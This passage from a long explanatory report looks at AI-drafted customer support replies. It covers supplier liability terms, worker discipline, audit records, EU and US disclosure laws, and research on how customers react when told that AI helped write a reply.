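It is much harder for the shop to claim against the supplier. Suppose the shop pays £30,000 a year for the software, and a faulty update leads to 2,000 wrong promises that cost £40 each to honour, or £80,000 in total. Even if the shop proved that the supplier had broken the contract, the liability cap would limit its compensation to £30,000. It might get nothing, because both contracts disclaim most warranties and exclude many indirect losses.

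Intercom's terms cover both its drafting tool and its AI agent, Fin. Their instruction to evaluate output before relying on it makes sense for a draft, but nobody reads each of Fin's messages before the customer does. In a guide for buyers' legal and security teams, Intercom makes the buyer responsible for testing Fin's training before launch. That is more realistic than reviewing every message, but it still leaves the buyer responsible for errors the tests miss.

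Other suppliers use similar terms. Helpshift's *Product Specific Terms* tell buyers to evaluate output, including by human review, before relying on it. Natterbox's *AI Product Addendum* excludes liability for losses caused by the buyer's failure to "review, test, or appropriately oversee" the AI. If the shop's worker misses an error in a draft, Natterbox can cite her mistake as a further defence against the shop.

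Companies that supply the underlying models protect themselves in the same way. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the business customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output, with human review where appropriate. The terms for Anthropic's models on AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* also leave that evaluation to the customer. A drafting-tool company that accepts such terms has good reason to pass them on to the shop. *LAAF* points out that these layers of suppliers can leave nobody with overall responsibility, but it is easier to see who bears the financial loss. Most of it stays with the shop, which is last in the chain and has to deal with the customer.

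*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier industrial disasters, criticises this pattern, arguing that putting a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors while AI providers disclaim responsibility for the harm. Suppliers have a fair defence when the shop's own documents caused the error, because they can't check every client's returns policy. Their defence is weaker when the correct page was available but their search software retrieved the old one, or when they changed the model without warning.

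A large buyer may be able to negotiate better terms, such as notice before the supplier changes the model, access to full logs, and compensation if the software ignores a current document. Buyers should also read the terms for individual features. Under Zendesk's agreement, for example, its *Supplemental Terms* (2026) take priority over the main contract where the two conflict. Courts may also refuse to enforce some of these limits.

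### Discipline for following or rejecting the AI

None of these contracts makes the worker pay, but the shop could still discipline her. Disciplining a worker can protect everyone else, as a case from policing shows. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Green reports that the three companies behind the technology all blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, said that facial recognition hadn't failed, and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline.

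Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so Green places more of the responsibility on the companies and the police leaders who chose to use it. By the same reasoning, a manager who knows that a drafting tool often cites outdated pages shouldn't treat each wrong reply as a separate failure by a careless worker.

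An employer can also discourage people from rejecting the AI. Green notes that some American agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, but if a support company applied it to dismissed drafts, workers would find it easier to send a draft unedited than to dismiss it.

A fairer policy would protect a worker who rejects a draft in good faith, even if the draft turns out to be right. It would also rule out discipline for a missed error unless the worker had the knowledge, time and authority to catch it. Unions could bargain for the same protections, along with a limit on how many chats a worker has open at once and the right to see the records before a disciplinary meeting. These protections wouldn't cover a worker who knowingly sent a false reply.

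### The records needed to trace an error

Asking the AI why it wrote "30 days" won't settle who was at fault. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that an AI agent produces its explanation after the event, and recommends relying on records the surrounding software captures at the time. A useful record of an AI-drafted reply would contain the following.

| Record | What it helps establish |
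|---|---|
| The AI draft exactly as the worker saw it | Whether the error began with the AI or with her |
| The sources retrieved, their dates, and which ones she could open | Whether the page was out of date and whether she could check it |
| Her edits and the message sent | Who wrote each part |
| When the draft appeared and when she sent it, with the number of open chats | Whether she had time to review it |
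| The approver's name, and the names of those who set the policy and the tool's options | Who made the decisions that led to the error |
| The model version and its instructions | Whether a recent change might have caused the error |

The company should keep its own copy of these records, along with the alert log for any supervised AI. Intercom says it doesn't provide an archiving service and may delete a buyer's data once the contract ends. Zendesk lets buyers export most of their data for up to 30 days after a subscription ends, but a customer may complain after that.

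Managers could also use such a detailed log to monitor every pause a worker takes. A company can reduce that risk by opening individual records only for complaints and random audits, and by letting workers see and correct their own. A worker might point out that she spent a long gap on the phone to the warehouse, or that a source listed as available wouldn't open.

Who is to blame for an approved draft can depend on the conditions in which the worker approved it. In one version of the laptop case, the log shows that the worker had three chats open and sent the draft after six seconds. The only source on her screen was the old returns page, which a manager had been asked twice to remove. Most of the blame then belongs to the manager and to whoever set her workload. In another version, the current 14-day rule was beside the draft, she had one chat open, and she spent two minutes changing the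 greeting. It would then be fair to ask her why she left "30 days" in the draft.

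## Must customers be told that AI wrote or drafted a reply?

The electronics shop's manager can open the log to see whether AI wrote the 30-day reply, but the laptop's owner finds out only if somebody tells him. EU law generally requires an AI agent to identify itself to customers, and some US states require this in narrower circumstances. None of the laws discussed here clearly requires a notice on an AI draft that a worker has reviewed and sent. Not requiring one makes sense if she really checked the draft, but if she only clicked "approve", the customer gets neither a proper review nor a notice.

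### AI agents in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The provider is the body that supplies the system under its own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it under its authority. If the electronics shop rents an AI agent, the software supplier must therefore build in the notice. If the shop develops its own agent, the duty falls on the shop. The duty can also fall on the shop if it modifies a rented agent, for example with new training data, and runs it under the shop's name.

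The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which gives guidelines on applying the article, lists customer support chatbots among the systems that need a notice. The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that the other party is AI, but the Commission would limit this to cases with almost no doubt and gives helpdesk chatbots as an example that doesn't qualify. An AI agent also has to disclose whom it is acting for.

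Customers must get the notice by the start of their first interaction with the AI. The European Commission doesn't consider it enough to include a sentence in the terms and conditions, use a vague name such as "assistant", or state generally that the website uses AI. A chatbot could say that it is AI in its first message, and an email from an AI agent could have a label at the top. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders will probably be needed in riskier settings, including health advice and complaints handling. The system must also say that it is AI when a customer asks or seems to have mistaken it for a person. For example, if the laptop's owner writes that he hopes the "assistant" gets to go home soon, the AI agent has to tell him that it is AI.

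Breaking the AI Act's rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. But the European Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the article, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. They would apply after formal adoption, once every language version was ready, according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes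 them as adopted and offers them in more than 20 languages.

### Drafts that a worker sends

Article 50's first paragraph covers only direct interaction between people and AI. The European Commission gives AI tools that help customer service staff communicate as an example of indirect interaction, so customers don't normally have to be told about them. The customer is dealing with the worker, who decides what to send.

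The Commission adds that companies shouldn't use "the mere possibility" of human review or intervention to avoid the duty. A service that mixes AI and human replies must disclose the AI ones, unless they have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". A main interlocutor is presumably the person the customer is really talking to.

Supervised AI clearly needs a notice under these rules, because the AI agent sends its own messages. When an AI agent starts a chat and a worker takes over, the agent's messages need a notice, but messages the worker writes herself don't. A banner reading "You are talking to AI" would be false after the takeover. For phone calls, the Commission suggests reminders when the AI's role changes, and a written chat could do the same with a line such as "Maria has joined the chat".

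The Commission is more lenient about translation. It lists automatic translation tools among the systems that don't interact directly with people, so a worker could approve a reply in English and have software send it in Spanish without a notice, even if she can't read Spanish.

The guidelines are less clear when a worker approves every draft within seconds. The shop may owe no notice because a person sent the message, however carelessly, and the Commission treats AI output as indirect when another person passes it on. But the worker's click could also be seen as a formality, in which case the customer is receiving AI replies that nobody has properly reviewed and the shop may owe notice.

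The second reading fits the purpose of the duty better. The Commission says the notice should help people make informed decisions about what the AI tells them and avoid relying on it too much. The laptop's owner needs that help as much when a worker approves the 30-day draft without reading it as when an AI agent sends it. But the second reading would be awkward to enforce, because the duty falls on the supplier, who can't see how carefully the shop's workers read. A supplier could make its software add a notice whenever a worker sends a long draft within a few seconds, but workers would soon learn how long to wait to avoid the notice.

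Another part of Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that generate text to mark that text in a form that software can detect, with an exception for help with standard editing. Mishcon de Reya reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This may lead suppliers to mark AI drafts, but the marks won't tell customers much because people can't see them.

### How much review is enough

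The European Commission doesn't define "properly reviewed" for replies to customers. It describes human review in detail only for published text on matters of public interest, such as an AI-written news summary about a town council. Whoever uses AI to produce such text must label it, unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and somebody has taken editorial responsibility for it.

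For published text, human review means "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Spelling corrections, cursory approval and checks by another AI system don't count. If AI makes substantive changes after a person has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

None of this applies directly to support replies, because the Commission doesn't regard private correspondence as published, even when people write it for work. There are also reasons not to apply the whole definition to them. A support reply usually has one reader, who can write back with a question, while a news article can mislead thousands. The published-text exception also requires the publisher to name who is responsible and make contact details easy to find, which would add little to a message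 from a shop the customer is already talking to.

The requirement to examine the substance carries over much better. In both cases, human review replaces the notice, and checking only the wording isn't an adequate substitute. For the laptop draft, the worker would have to know or look up the returns policy and see that the 14-day rule for opened electronics applies. Changing "Hi" to "Good afternoon" wouldn't be enough. She also couldn't properly review a draft whose only source was an article she had no permission to open.

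Checking every fact from scratch would be excessive for many replies. A worker who has answered the same question about delivery times all week can reasonably rely on memory. The word "properly" leaves room for this, and a sensible regulator would probably expect more care over a refund or a medical symptom than over opening hours. This is an inference from the guidelines, though, and a court could decide that the review must be stricter or could be looser.

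The rule about later changes would cause problems for rewriting tools. If a worker checks a draft and then asks AI to shorten it, the new version may leave out an important word, such as "unopened". Under the standard for published text, she would have to check the reply again, and she would have to do the same if AI translated it. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision to exclude translation tools from the duty to give a notice, so the definition used for published text can't apply in full to customer replies.

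### Messages to patients in California

California similarly requires health providers to disclose AI-written messages unless a person reviews them. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must state that AI generated the message and explain how to contact a person. The statement must appear at the top of an email and stay visible throughout a chat. According to the National Law Review, the law took effect on 1 January 2025.

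Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption by amending the bill (Medical Board of California, 2024). The law is clearer than the EU guidelines about who must do the review, so an unlicensed receptionist can't remove the need for a notice by approving the draft. But it doesn't define what "reviewed" adds to "read", or specify whether the reviewer has to open the patient's record.

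Biro and colleagues found that physicians who read a draft don't always catch its errors. If a physician in California reads the draft with general stomach advice and misses the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, the law apparently doesn't require telling the parent that AI drafted the reply. The exemption also removes the duty to explain how to reach a person. The parent can probably reply to the physician, but if the child gets worse, clear instructions for reaching a person might matter more than the AI label.

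Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters fall outside the law, even if nobody has read them. Administrative and clinical messages may not always be easy to tell apart. Offering a child with those symptoms an appointment next Thursday looks like scheduling, but it also implies that the child can wait until then.

### State laws on bots in commerce

Utah requires ordinary businesses to disclose their use of AI, but usually only when customers ask. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), amended in 2026, requires disclosure when someone makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with AI or a human. People in licensed occupations, such as physicians, must disclose it unprompted in high-risk interactions, which include medical advice. A violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500. A business can't be fined over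 disclosure if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the interaction and throughout.

The law covers only AI that writes "with limited or no human oversight". An AI draft that a worker reads carefully falls outside it. A draft she approves without reading arguably has limited oversight, but the law doesn't define the term. The customer's wording may also matter. "Am I talking to a person?" is clearly a question about who the customer is dealing with, but a worker who sends AI drafts might honestly answer "yes" without mentioning the drafts. It is less clear that "Did AI write that last message?" is such a question.

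The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids businesses to use a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are engaging with a human, unless the business gives clear notice. The law has no exemption for human review, but a worker who sends an AI draft probably doesn't need an exemption, because the customer is dealing with a human. If her job is just clicking "approve" hundreds of times an hour, though, one could argue that "any other computer technology" covers the arrangement.

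California's general bot law is narrower. According to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025), it applies when someone uses a bot to knowingly deceive a person about the content of a message, to promote a sale or influence a vote. A bot is an online account whose activity is all or nearly all automated. The law probably doesn't cover an AI agent that gives an honest but mistaken answer to a customer who has already paid. Where the law does apply, a business can avoid liability by disclosing the bot, and the California Assembly says this disclosure must be clear and conspicuous. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have changed the law, but a committee held the bill in August 2025.

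Colorado has moved away from general chatbot notices. On 14 May 2026, its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. GLACIS (2026), a guide for companies, appears to list the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI among the parts lawmakers dropped. An official summary by Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a notice whenever consumers interact with automated decision-making technology, but the law's text is narrower.

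The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to give notice when the technology it covers materially influences an important decision about someone, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. A laptop return isn't one of these decisions. The act also excludes tools that people use solely to draft or summarise information for human review of administrative processing.

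| Law | Does an AI agent need a notice? | Does human review remove it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Yes, unless the AI is obvious | Yes, if people properly review and send the reply as the main contact | In force |
| California, AB 3030 | Yes, for patients' clinical information | Yes, if a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews it | In force |
| Utah | If the customer asks, or unprompted for high-risk licensed services | Probably, since the law covers only AI with little or no oversight | In force, with 2026 amendments |
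| Maine | If customers might otherwise think it human | Not mentioned, but probably | Enacted in 2025 |
| California, bot law | Only for certain deception about sales or votes | Probably, since a bot must be almost wholly automated | In force; the 2025 bill stalled in committee |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Only if it materially influences an important decision | Drafting for human review of administrative work is excluded | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

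Colorado's act has the most useful definition of review in any of these laws. When automated technology contributes to a decision that harms someone, that person can ask for "meaningful human review" where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review and have authority to change the decision. She must also consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the system's output, and not "default to the system output".

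This definition covers decisions, not ordinary support replies, but a company could adopt it for those too. For the laptop, the primary evidence would be the current returns policy and the order record. The definition has no time requirement, but a worker can't consider either document in four seconds.

### Neither a review nor a notice

When a company doesn't have to disclose AI use if a worker reviews the reply, it can protect customers in two ways. It can tell them that AI wrote the reply, so they know to be careful, or have a worker check it, so they should have less need to be. If workers approve drafts without checking them, the company omits the notice without doing the review that justifies omitting it. The customer sees a reply under a worker's name that looks exactly like one the worker has checked.

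Approving a draft can also take only seconds. At four seconds each, a worker could send 900 an hour. If a click counted as review, the company could leave out 900 notices for each hour she worked. A company that expects customers to dislike AI labels would then have a reason to pay people just to click.

The exemption for reviewed drafts still makes sense. A worker who corrects "30 days" to "14 days" helps the customer more than an AI disclosure label does. If reviewed drafts needed the same notice as unreviewed ones, companies would have one less reason to pay for reviewers. But these laws reward review without specifying how a company should prove that it happened.

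The records that help trace an error could also support the exemption. If a customer complained, the shop would have to show what the worker saw and how long she had to review it. Those records can't prove that she paid attention, so a regulator could also ask what share of deliberately planted errors the shop's reviewers catch. None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate, and a fixed one would be hard to choose, because 60% may be acceptable for wrong answers about delivery slots but isn't for missed emergencies. Still, a company that has never measured its catch rate has little basis for claiming that its review protects anyone.

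### Should every draft have a label?

The simplest way to close the gap would be to label every message that began as an AI draft, whether or not anyone reviewed it. The best argument for this is that customers can't see the review. If every draft were labeled, regulators wouldn't have to decide what counts as a proper review, and companies would gain nothing by rubber-stamping drafts. Labeling would also be more candid. A customer who reads "I've looked into this for you" above a worker's name will assume that the worker has done so, and may want to know that software wrote the sentence before anyone had looked into the problem.

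Labelling the message also has a practical benefit. A customer who knows that AI drafted the reply could check the returns page before he posts the laptop. If he complains, he could mention the draft and suggest that an old document may have caused the error, without needing access to the company's log.

The opposing view is that a worker who adopts a draft makes it her own. People have long signed letters that others wrote, and companies don't label replies that workers copy from templates. The customer needs a correct answer that the company will honour. On this view, the worker's name shows him that a person is responsible for the reply, and a label would suggest that nobody is.

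A universal label might also mislead customers. The eye doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study gave better answers with AI drafts than without them, so a label that made patients doubt the draft-based answers would have steered them towards the worse ones. The rule would also be hard to apply, because workers retype suggestions, keep one sentence out of five or use AI only to correct grammar, and it isn't obvious which of these replies should have a label.

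People may also stop noticing a label they see on everything. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and therefore wants notices to be proportionate. A label would at least have distinguished some chats from others on Taobao, where workers used a draft in about a fifth of chats, but it would give customers almost no information at a company that drafts nearly every reply with AI.

The comparison with a signed letter works only if the sender has read it, so the case for no label is strong only when a worker has checked the substance of the draft. A reasonable policy would be to leave properly reviewed drafts unlabelled and label the rest, while telling customers once, in plain language, that staff use AI to help write replies. The shop could go further with a line such as "I've checked this against our current returns policy". Customers would learn more from that line than from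 an AI label, and the worker would have to check the policy before she could honestly send it.

### People working behind a service sold as AI

Some companies instead hide that people do the work and present the service as AI, perhaps because the software isn't ready or because investors pay more for automation.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on shopping websites. According to the indictment, its automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Prosecutors alleged that Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors with false claims about the technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also sued him.

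The alleged victims were investors, so the case doesn't establish that customers have a right to know about the people behind an AI persona. Article 50 doesn't give them one either, because it requires companies to disclose AI, not people presented as AI. General consumer law may fill part of the gap. The European Commission points out that AI can be a main characteristic of a service, such as a chatbot subscription, and that EU law already prohibits misleading customers about main characteristics. A company that sold AI coaching and had people type the advice could therefore be breaking the law. The argument is weaker for the electronics shop, since the customer bought a laptop and the chat came with it.

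Customers can still have good reasons to care whether a person is involved. Someone might tell a chatbot about a debt or an embarrassing symptom because they believe nobody will read it. They may also distrust a correct answer because they think a machine wrote it, even though a worker looked up their order.

Supervised AI can create the same false impression on a smaller scale. A worker may be reading a chat labelled "AI" and may start typing in it. A notice could cover both: "AI answers first. Our staff can read this chat and may join it." The software should show when a worker joins, so the customer knows who is answering before he decides what to tell her.

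## How do people react when they learn that AI helped write a reply?

People often like AI-written replies at least as much as human ones, but they like the same replies less once they believe that AI wrote them. They also tend to trust someone less for admitting to using AI, and less still if somebody else reveals it. A company whose customers rate AI drafts highly could therefore be wrong to assume that they wouldn't mind knowing that AI wrote them.

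### Liking the text and disliking the label

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separated the effect of a reply's text from the effect of telling readers who wrote it. The researchers surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina in late 2023. Members read replies to three invented messages: a request for a refill, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote one reply to each message, and GPT-3.5 wrote another, which physicians checked and barely changed. The researchers randomly attributed each reply to a human or to AI, or gave no author, so some of the labels were false.

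On a five-point scale, the AI's text scored 0.30 points higher than physicians' text for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for making people feel cared for. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The label's effect did not clearly differ between AI and physician text. If both were labelled honestly, an AI reply would therefore still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a physician's reply (0.30 − 0.13).

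The label also had about the same effect for a refill as for a possible cancer, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference. The respondents were older and more educated than the members who didn't reply, and none was waiting for an answer about their own health.

The label mattered more in an experiment on emotional support. For *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Each person then received a reply from a stranger or Microsoft's Bing Chat, labeled correctly or incorrectly as human or AI. The course page *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* reanalyzes the study's public data on 455 people. On a seven-point scale of feeling heard, AI replies averaged 5.74 and human replies 5.17. Replies labeled as AI averaged 5.13, and those labeled as human averaged 5.81.

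The gain from the AI's text and the loss from the label were about the same size. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were true. The AI label lowered people's sense of connection with the responder by 0.93 points, but their rating of how accurately the reply understood them by only 0.32. The laptop's owner mostly wants a correct answer about his refund, so an AI label might bother him less than it would bother someone looking for sympathy.

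However, people don't always prefer the AI's text. The strangers in Yin and colleagues' experiment had no training in emotional support, and physicians' messages are often very short. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* found higher satisfaction with AI replies but suggested that the clinicians' extreme brevity may have lowered satisfaction with their replies. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, 129 people compared discharge texts from an emergency eye clinic without knowing who had written them. They found the clinicians' texts more empathic than GPT-5's, and their overall preferences were roughly balanced.

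### Trust in the person who admits it

A customer who likes a reply can still think less of the person who sent it after learning that AI helped write it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than those who did not. Those who disclosed it included professors, supervisors, analysts and investment funds. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the researchers' own account, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025).

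Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, which is people's sense that someone is doing a job properly. Many people expect writing and thinking to take human effort, so disclosing AI help can look like admitting to doing something wrong. The effect persisted when the disclosure was worded differently and when it was mandatory. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, they add that calling AI "just a tool" doesn't help.

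The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Frequent use of AI didn't reduce it, so customers won't necessarily stop minding just because they use chatbots themselves.

Customer support may differ from these situations, because a student expects a professor to read an essay personally, while a customer asking about a returns deadline may not care who typed the answer. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that disclosure has had mixed effects in advertising, and that the experiments it reviews used only American, Dutch and British samples.

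### Does it help to say that a person reviewed the draft?

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested whether telling readers that a person had checked the AI's work avoids the penalty. Across two experiments, 2,280 people read the same medical advice, labelled as coming from a physician, from AI or from both. In the second experiment, the joint label was "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor".

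Advice with the joint label did no better than advice credited to AI alone. In the first experiment, people rated both as less reliable than advice credited to a physician, a small effect of nearly 0.3 of a standard deviation. In the second, they were also less willing to follow either. Only the joint label was accurate, because a physician had edited ChatGPT's text for every answer.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that human involvement helps more than this. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 1,010 people said how much they would trust clinical trial documents written by AI alone, written by AI and reviewed by a person, or written by people without AI. *Label Over Logic?* describes an experiment on how people judge faulty arguments in comments with different author labels. Two labels combined a human and AI, one naming the human first and the other naming the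 AI first.

| Study and measure | AI alone | AI and a person | A person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues: reliability of medical advice | Lower | No better than AI alone | Higher |
| *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*: "some" or "a lot" of trust | 43.4% | 74.7% | 85.6% |
| *Label Over Logic?*: average trust score | 2.93 | 3.06 with AI first, 3.39 with the human first | 3.69 |

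The difference probably comes partly from how the researchers asked. People in the patient survey considered all three arrangements, including one explicitly without human review, and had no document to read. Reis and colleagues showed each person real advice with a single label. A customer is in much the same position as those readers, so adding "reviewed by our staff" may not restore much trust.

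More precise wording might still help, because a short label can make people think AI did more than it did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the US and UK. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, which the researchers attribute to readers assuming that AI had done everything. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers rated research abstracts labelled as human-written and AI-edited highest for clarity, and those labelled as entirely AI-written lowest for quality and trust.

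At Duke, 893 people ranked five possible notices, and a third put the shortest one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The health system planned to use it. This wording is accurate if the physician substantially rewrote the draft, but if she only approved it, the notice credits her with the software's writing. "AI drafted this message and Dr. T. checked it" would be more honest, provided she did check it.

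### Finding out from somebody else

Keeping quiet about AI use avoids the penalty for disclosure only as long as nobody finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person admitted it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long et al. found that readers of public health messages didn't suspect AI when the text was of professional quality and had no label, but learning about it afterwards substantially damaged their trust in the source.

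The choice can be put as a simple comparison. If disclosure costs a company an amount of trust d, exposure costs x, and the chance of exposure is p, then silence costs more on average when

p × x > d

If exposure did three times as much damage as disclosure, for example, staying silent would be the worse choice whenever the chance of exposure was above one in three. A customer is unlikely to discover on his own that AI drafted the reply he received. But a former employee or a leaked log could expose thousands of AI-drafted replies at once, and the customers who had liked those replies most might feel the most foolish.

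### The Koko episode

The best-known dispute over hidden AI drafts involved Koko, a nonprofit service where people post anonymously about their problems and other users reply with encouragement. Most users are adolescents, according to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023). For a few days in October 2022, Koko let the people replying ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for a draft they could send, edit or reject. The trial covered about 30,000 messages and 4,000 people.

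Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter on 6 January 2023 that users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times had halved. But he said Koko had withdrawn the feature because "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people and then told them afterwards. Morris denied this, telling Vice (*Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling*, 2023) that each AI-assisted message had carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot" from the start, and that Koko had introduced users to the idea when they joined. He told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*) that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team, who had come to find the messages sterile.

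Even if every message had the note, it may not have told users much. Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, calls it cryptic. Users already exchanged messages through a bot called Koko, so they could easily have thought the bot had only delivered the reply. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, quotes the service's introduction on the chat platform Discord, which promised "real people who truly get you". Morris also called the feature "opt-in", but he was describing an option for helpers. Grohol could find no clear way for recipients to refuse.

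No ethics board reviewed the trial. Morris argued that it would have been exempt from the usual consent rules because Koko collected no identifying information and didn't plan to publish the results. Edwards noted in a correction that the US law critics first cited applies only to federal research, so Koko may not have broken any law. But the ethicist Art Caplan said in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* that people with mental health problems need to give clear consent and that an independent committee should review what they are told.

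Koko is poor evidence that people reject AI-assisted support once they know about it. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reports that users disliked the messages after learning of the AI, but Morris had told Gizmodo that he meant his own team. If his later account is right, users rated the messages highly while they could see the note. Gizmodo also observed that the public anger came mainly from people on Twitter. That anger shows how outsiders react to apparent concealment, not how the people who had asked Koko for help reacted.

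### Is lower satisfaction a reason to keep quiet?

Where the law lets a company choose whether to label AI use, a manager could argue that a label makes customers less happy without improving the reply. The experiments partly support this argument. Altay and Gilardi's label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, so it made readers more doubtful without making them better at spotting errors. In Reis and colleagues' second experiment, mentioning AI made people less willing to follow advice that a physician had checked. A patient who ignores good advice because of a label could come to harm.

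Cavalier and her co-authors nevertheless favour disclosure. They consider the loss of satisfaction small, since 78% of people were satisfied with a reply labelled as AI and 82% with one labelled as human. They also argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that clinicians already hold more power than patients and shouldn't add to it by hiding things.

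A more basic problem with using satisfaction to justify silence is that a high rating from someone who doesn't know about the AI doesn't show that they approve of not being told. Suppose the electronics shop sold refurbished laptops as new. Customers might be delighted with them and then less pleased to learn the truth, even though the laptops worked perfectly. The shop couldn't use their disappointment as a reason to hide the truth, because it shows that they cared whether the laptops were new.

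People also care about the source when they can choose it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether a human or ChatGPT would respond to an upsetting situation, and always told them the truth about the source. *The AI Empathy Paradox* reports that 57% to 62% chose a human across the four studies, even though participants rated the AI's responses higher. The preference was modest, but a company that hides the source prevents people from acting on it.

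A company owes customers this information if it gives them a good reason to act differently, and a drop in ratings doesn't always show that it does. Some customers might rate a support worker lower if they learned which country she lived in, and a shop would be right not to tell them. For the laptop's owner, whether there is a good reason depends mainly on whether the worker checked the 30-day reply. But someone who asked Koko for support from "real people" had a reason to care even if the reply was faultless, because they wanted to hear from a person.

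Lower satisfaction is therefore a reason to word a notice carefully and make sure replies are really reviewed, but not a good reason to withhold a fact that customers would use.

### When people are mistaken for machines

People also mistake human replies for a chatbot's. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, 392 Americans tried to tell chatbot replies to patients from human ones. They identified each kind correctly about 65% of the time, so they attributed roughly a third of the human replies to a chatbot.

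No one knows how often this happens to support workers, but it probably loses them some goodwill. The false labels in the Duke survey and in Yin and colleagues' experiment lowered people's opinion of human replies about as much as their opinion of AI replies. Suspicion alone can have a similar effect. Wenger and colleagues describe a study in which people found replies labeled as human less empathetic the more they suspected that AI had edited them.

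In a 2019 study by Jakesch and colleagues, people read profiles that were all written by humans. They distrusted the ones they suspected were AI-written, but only when they believed the set included both human and AI profiles. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers saw unlabelled posts and had no reason to wonder who wrote them. They trusted the AI-altered posts as much as the human-written ones.

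This is a problem for a shop that tells customers once that its staff use AI to help write replies. The shop is being honest, but its customers now know they are reading a mixture of human and AI writing, and Jakesch and colleagues' readers became suspicious in that situation. A worker who spends ten minutes on the phone to the warehouse and types her own answer may get no credit for it. She can reduce that risk by including something only a person working on the case would know, such as the name of the colleague who found the missing parcel.

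## What else are customers owed?

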